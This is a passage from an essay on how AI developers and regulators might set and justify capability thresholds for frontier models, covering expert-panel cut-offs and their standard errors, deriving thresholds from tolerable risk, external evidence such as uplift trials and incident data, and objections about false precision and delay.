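Suppose the developer uses the earlier rule of adding safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent. On a bell curve, that means treating a model as safe only if it scores at least 1.28 standard errors below the cut-off. That margin is about 5.4 tasks here, so the model would have to complete 21 or fewer. A model that completes 26 gets the safeguards as a precaution, as Claude Opus 4 did.

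A third panel might still leave the model's score too close to the cut score to classify. If the panel chose 26, the mean would be 26.7 and the standard error 1.8, and the result would remain undetermined. The developer therefore needs a written rule for such results before testing.

It should also publish each panelist's judgments, anonymously if necessary. Outsiders could then calculate one cut-off from the easy tasks and another from the difficult ones, as critics did for the national school assessment, and see whether they differ.

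### Working back from a tolerable risk

Both panels started from a description of an ability, and neither had to explain why that ability is too dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting a step earlier, with the amount of harm society will accept. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely shouldn't occur more than once in a billion flight hours.

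In their method, a company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Specialists then build a risk model that traces the paths from an AI system's abilities to that harm. Finally, they look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. In Kane's terms, setting the limit is a policy decision about how much risk is acceptable, and the risk model gives a reason to connect that decision to a particular ability.

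Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most one percentage point. Specialists estimate that five groups try each year and that each has a 0.2 percent chance of success, so the chance without the model is about 1 percent. A model that doubled every group's chance would raise the total to about 2 percent, which is the limit, so the capability threshold would be an uplift of 2.

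The same limit allows an uplift of 6 if only one group tries each year, but 1.25 if 20 groups try. Nobody knows the number of groups well, and the chance of success is no easier to estimate, so the calculation can support almost any threshold a company wants.

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. The method still has an advantage over a bare figure like 2.8, because an outsider can see that the disagreement is about the number of groups and look for better evidence on that.

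Experts in the survey gave only mild support to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (an average of 0.54). They gave more support to basing them on threat models (1.05), which describe how harm could come about but don't necessarily estimate how likely it is. Private-sector participants were neutral on using risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else was mildly in favor (0.70).

### External evidence: checks the panel can't supply

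Frontier Model Forum describes three ways in which developers assess models, and they differ greatly in what they can show about a threshold.

In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model does worse on every evaluation, it is probably safe too. Like equating on the nursing exam, this method carries an earlier judgment forward without testing it, so any error about the older model would carry over to the new one.

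A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. The developer usually needs an expert baseline, which is the score human specialists get on the same test. McCaslin and colleagues ask the developer to report who the specialists were and how it recruited and motivated them. These details matter because OpenAI based one of its cut-offs on 12 experts. A baseline can show only that a model matches a specialist on a test, so someone still has to show that attackers are short of specialists and that a model could replace one.

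A threat simulation comes closest to answering the question, because it is an uplift trial that covers a large part of an attack. Experts in the survey only moderately supported (0.61) using such trials to guide thresholds, perhaps because they are expensive and leave out much of a real attack.

A developer could set its cut-off using several methods, such as a panel, an expert baseline and a trial, and publish all the results even if they differ, as Kentucky did.

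One company has too few models to trace how novices' success rises with a model's test score. Regulators could help, because a government institute could run a single trial with models from several companies and give all the models the same written tests. Every developer could then use the resulting curve, which none of them would have designed.

Incident data would be easiest to collect where companies already keep records. Koessler and colleagues suggest using near misses and small-scale harm to help identify dangerous capabilities. The most useful incidents would involve models just below a threshold, so the EU would need to extend its reporting duty to models somewhat below its own threshold.

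All of this evidence needs a scheduled review. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for stating how often it tests its models. Naver, a South Korean company, did nearly as well with its rule of testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. These schedules cover when to compare a model with the cut-off, but not when to reconsider the cut-off itself. A company could review its cut-offs every six months, or sooner if a model below the cut-off is involved in a serious incident or if most new models score near the maximum.

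When an AI developer replaces a test, it usually still has last year's models, so it can give them the new test and see which new score matches the old cut-off. A nursing board can't do the same because last year's candidates are no longer available to retest. OpenAI could have made this comparison when it retired its hacking exercises.

### Would this be false precision?

Someone might object that a cut-off of 27 with a standard error of 3 looks scientific but rests on guesses about something nobody has seen. Glass made a similar complaint about school tests. In the survey, 32 percent of experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, the highest share of neutral answers to any statement.

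The objection is weaker than it sounds, because companies already use exact figures. OpenAI has a cut-off of 36.4 percent on one biology test, and Anthropic had an uplift cut-off of 2.8. Publishing a standard error would make these figures look less exact.

It is right about what the standard error leaves out. The 3 points measure how much panels differ, not whether a model that completes 27 practice tasks can break into a real network. If it can't, both panels are wrong. A developer should state this limitation next to the number. Some thresholds would be better without a number. Few people could judge whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, and assembling two panels of them may be impossible. A written judgment that records who disagreed and why would be more honest than an average of their guesses.

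### Would it be too slow?

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write safety reports on tight commercial schedules, and they found that a report could meet many of their criteria with a few sentences. Convening a panel takes longer because recruiting members can take months.

A cut-off is set for a test rather than for a particular model, so the panels can meet before the model exists. OpenAI had no time to convene a panel in the few days before it announced that Astra might be Critical, but it could have convened one in the spring.

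Uplift trials are too slow for clearing each new model before release. Companies had already released stronger models by the time the results of the trial with 153 novices came out. A developer should therefore use such trials to check its written tests, and repeat the trials as models improve.

The delay in getting evidence is dangerous if a company releases a model without safeguards while its status is undetermined. If safeguards apply until the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold, the delay mostly burdens the company, which can shorten it by paying for the next panel or trial.
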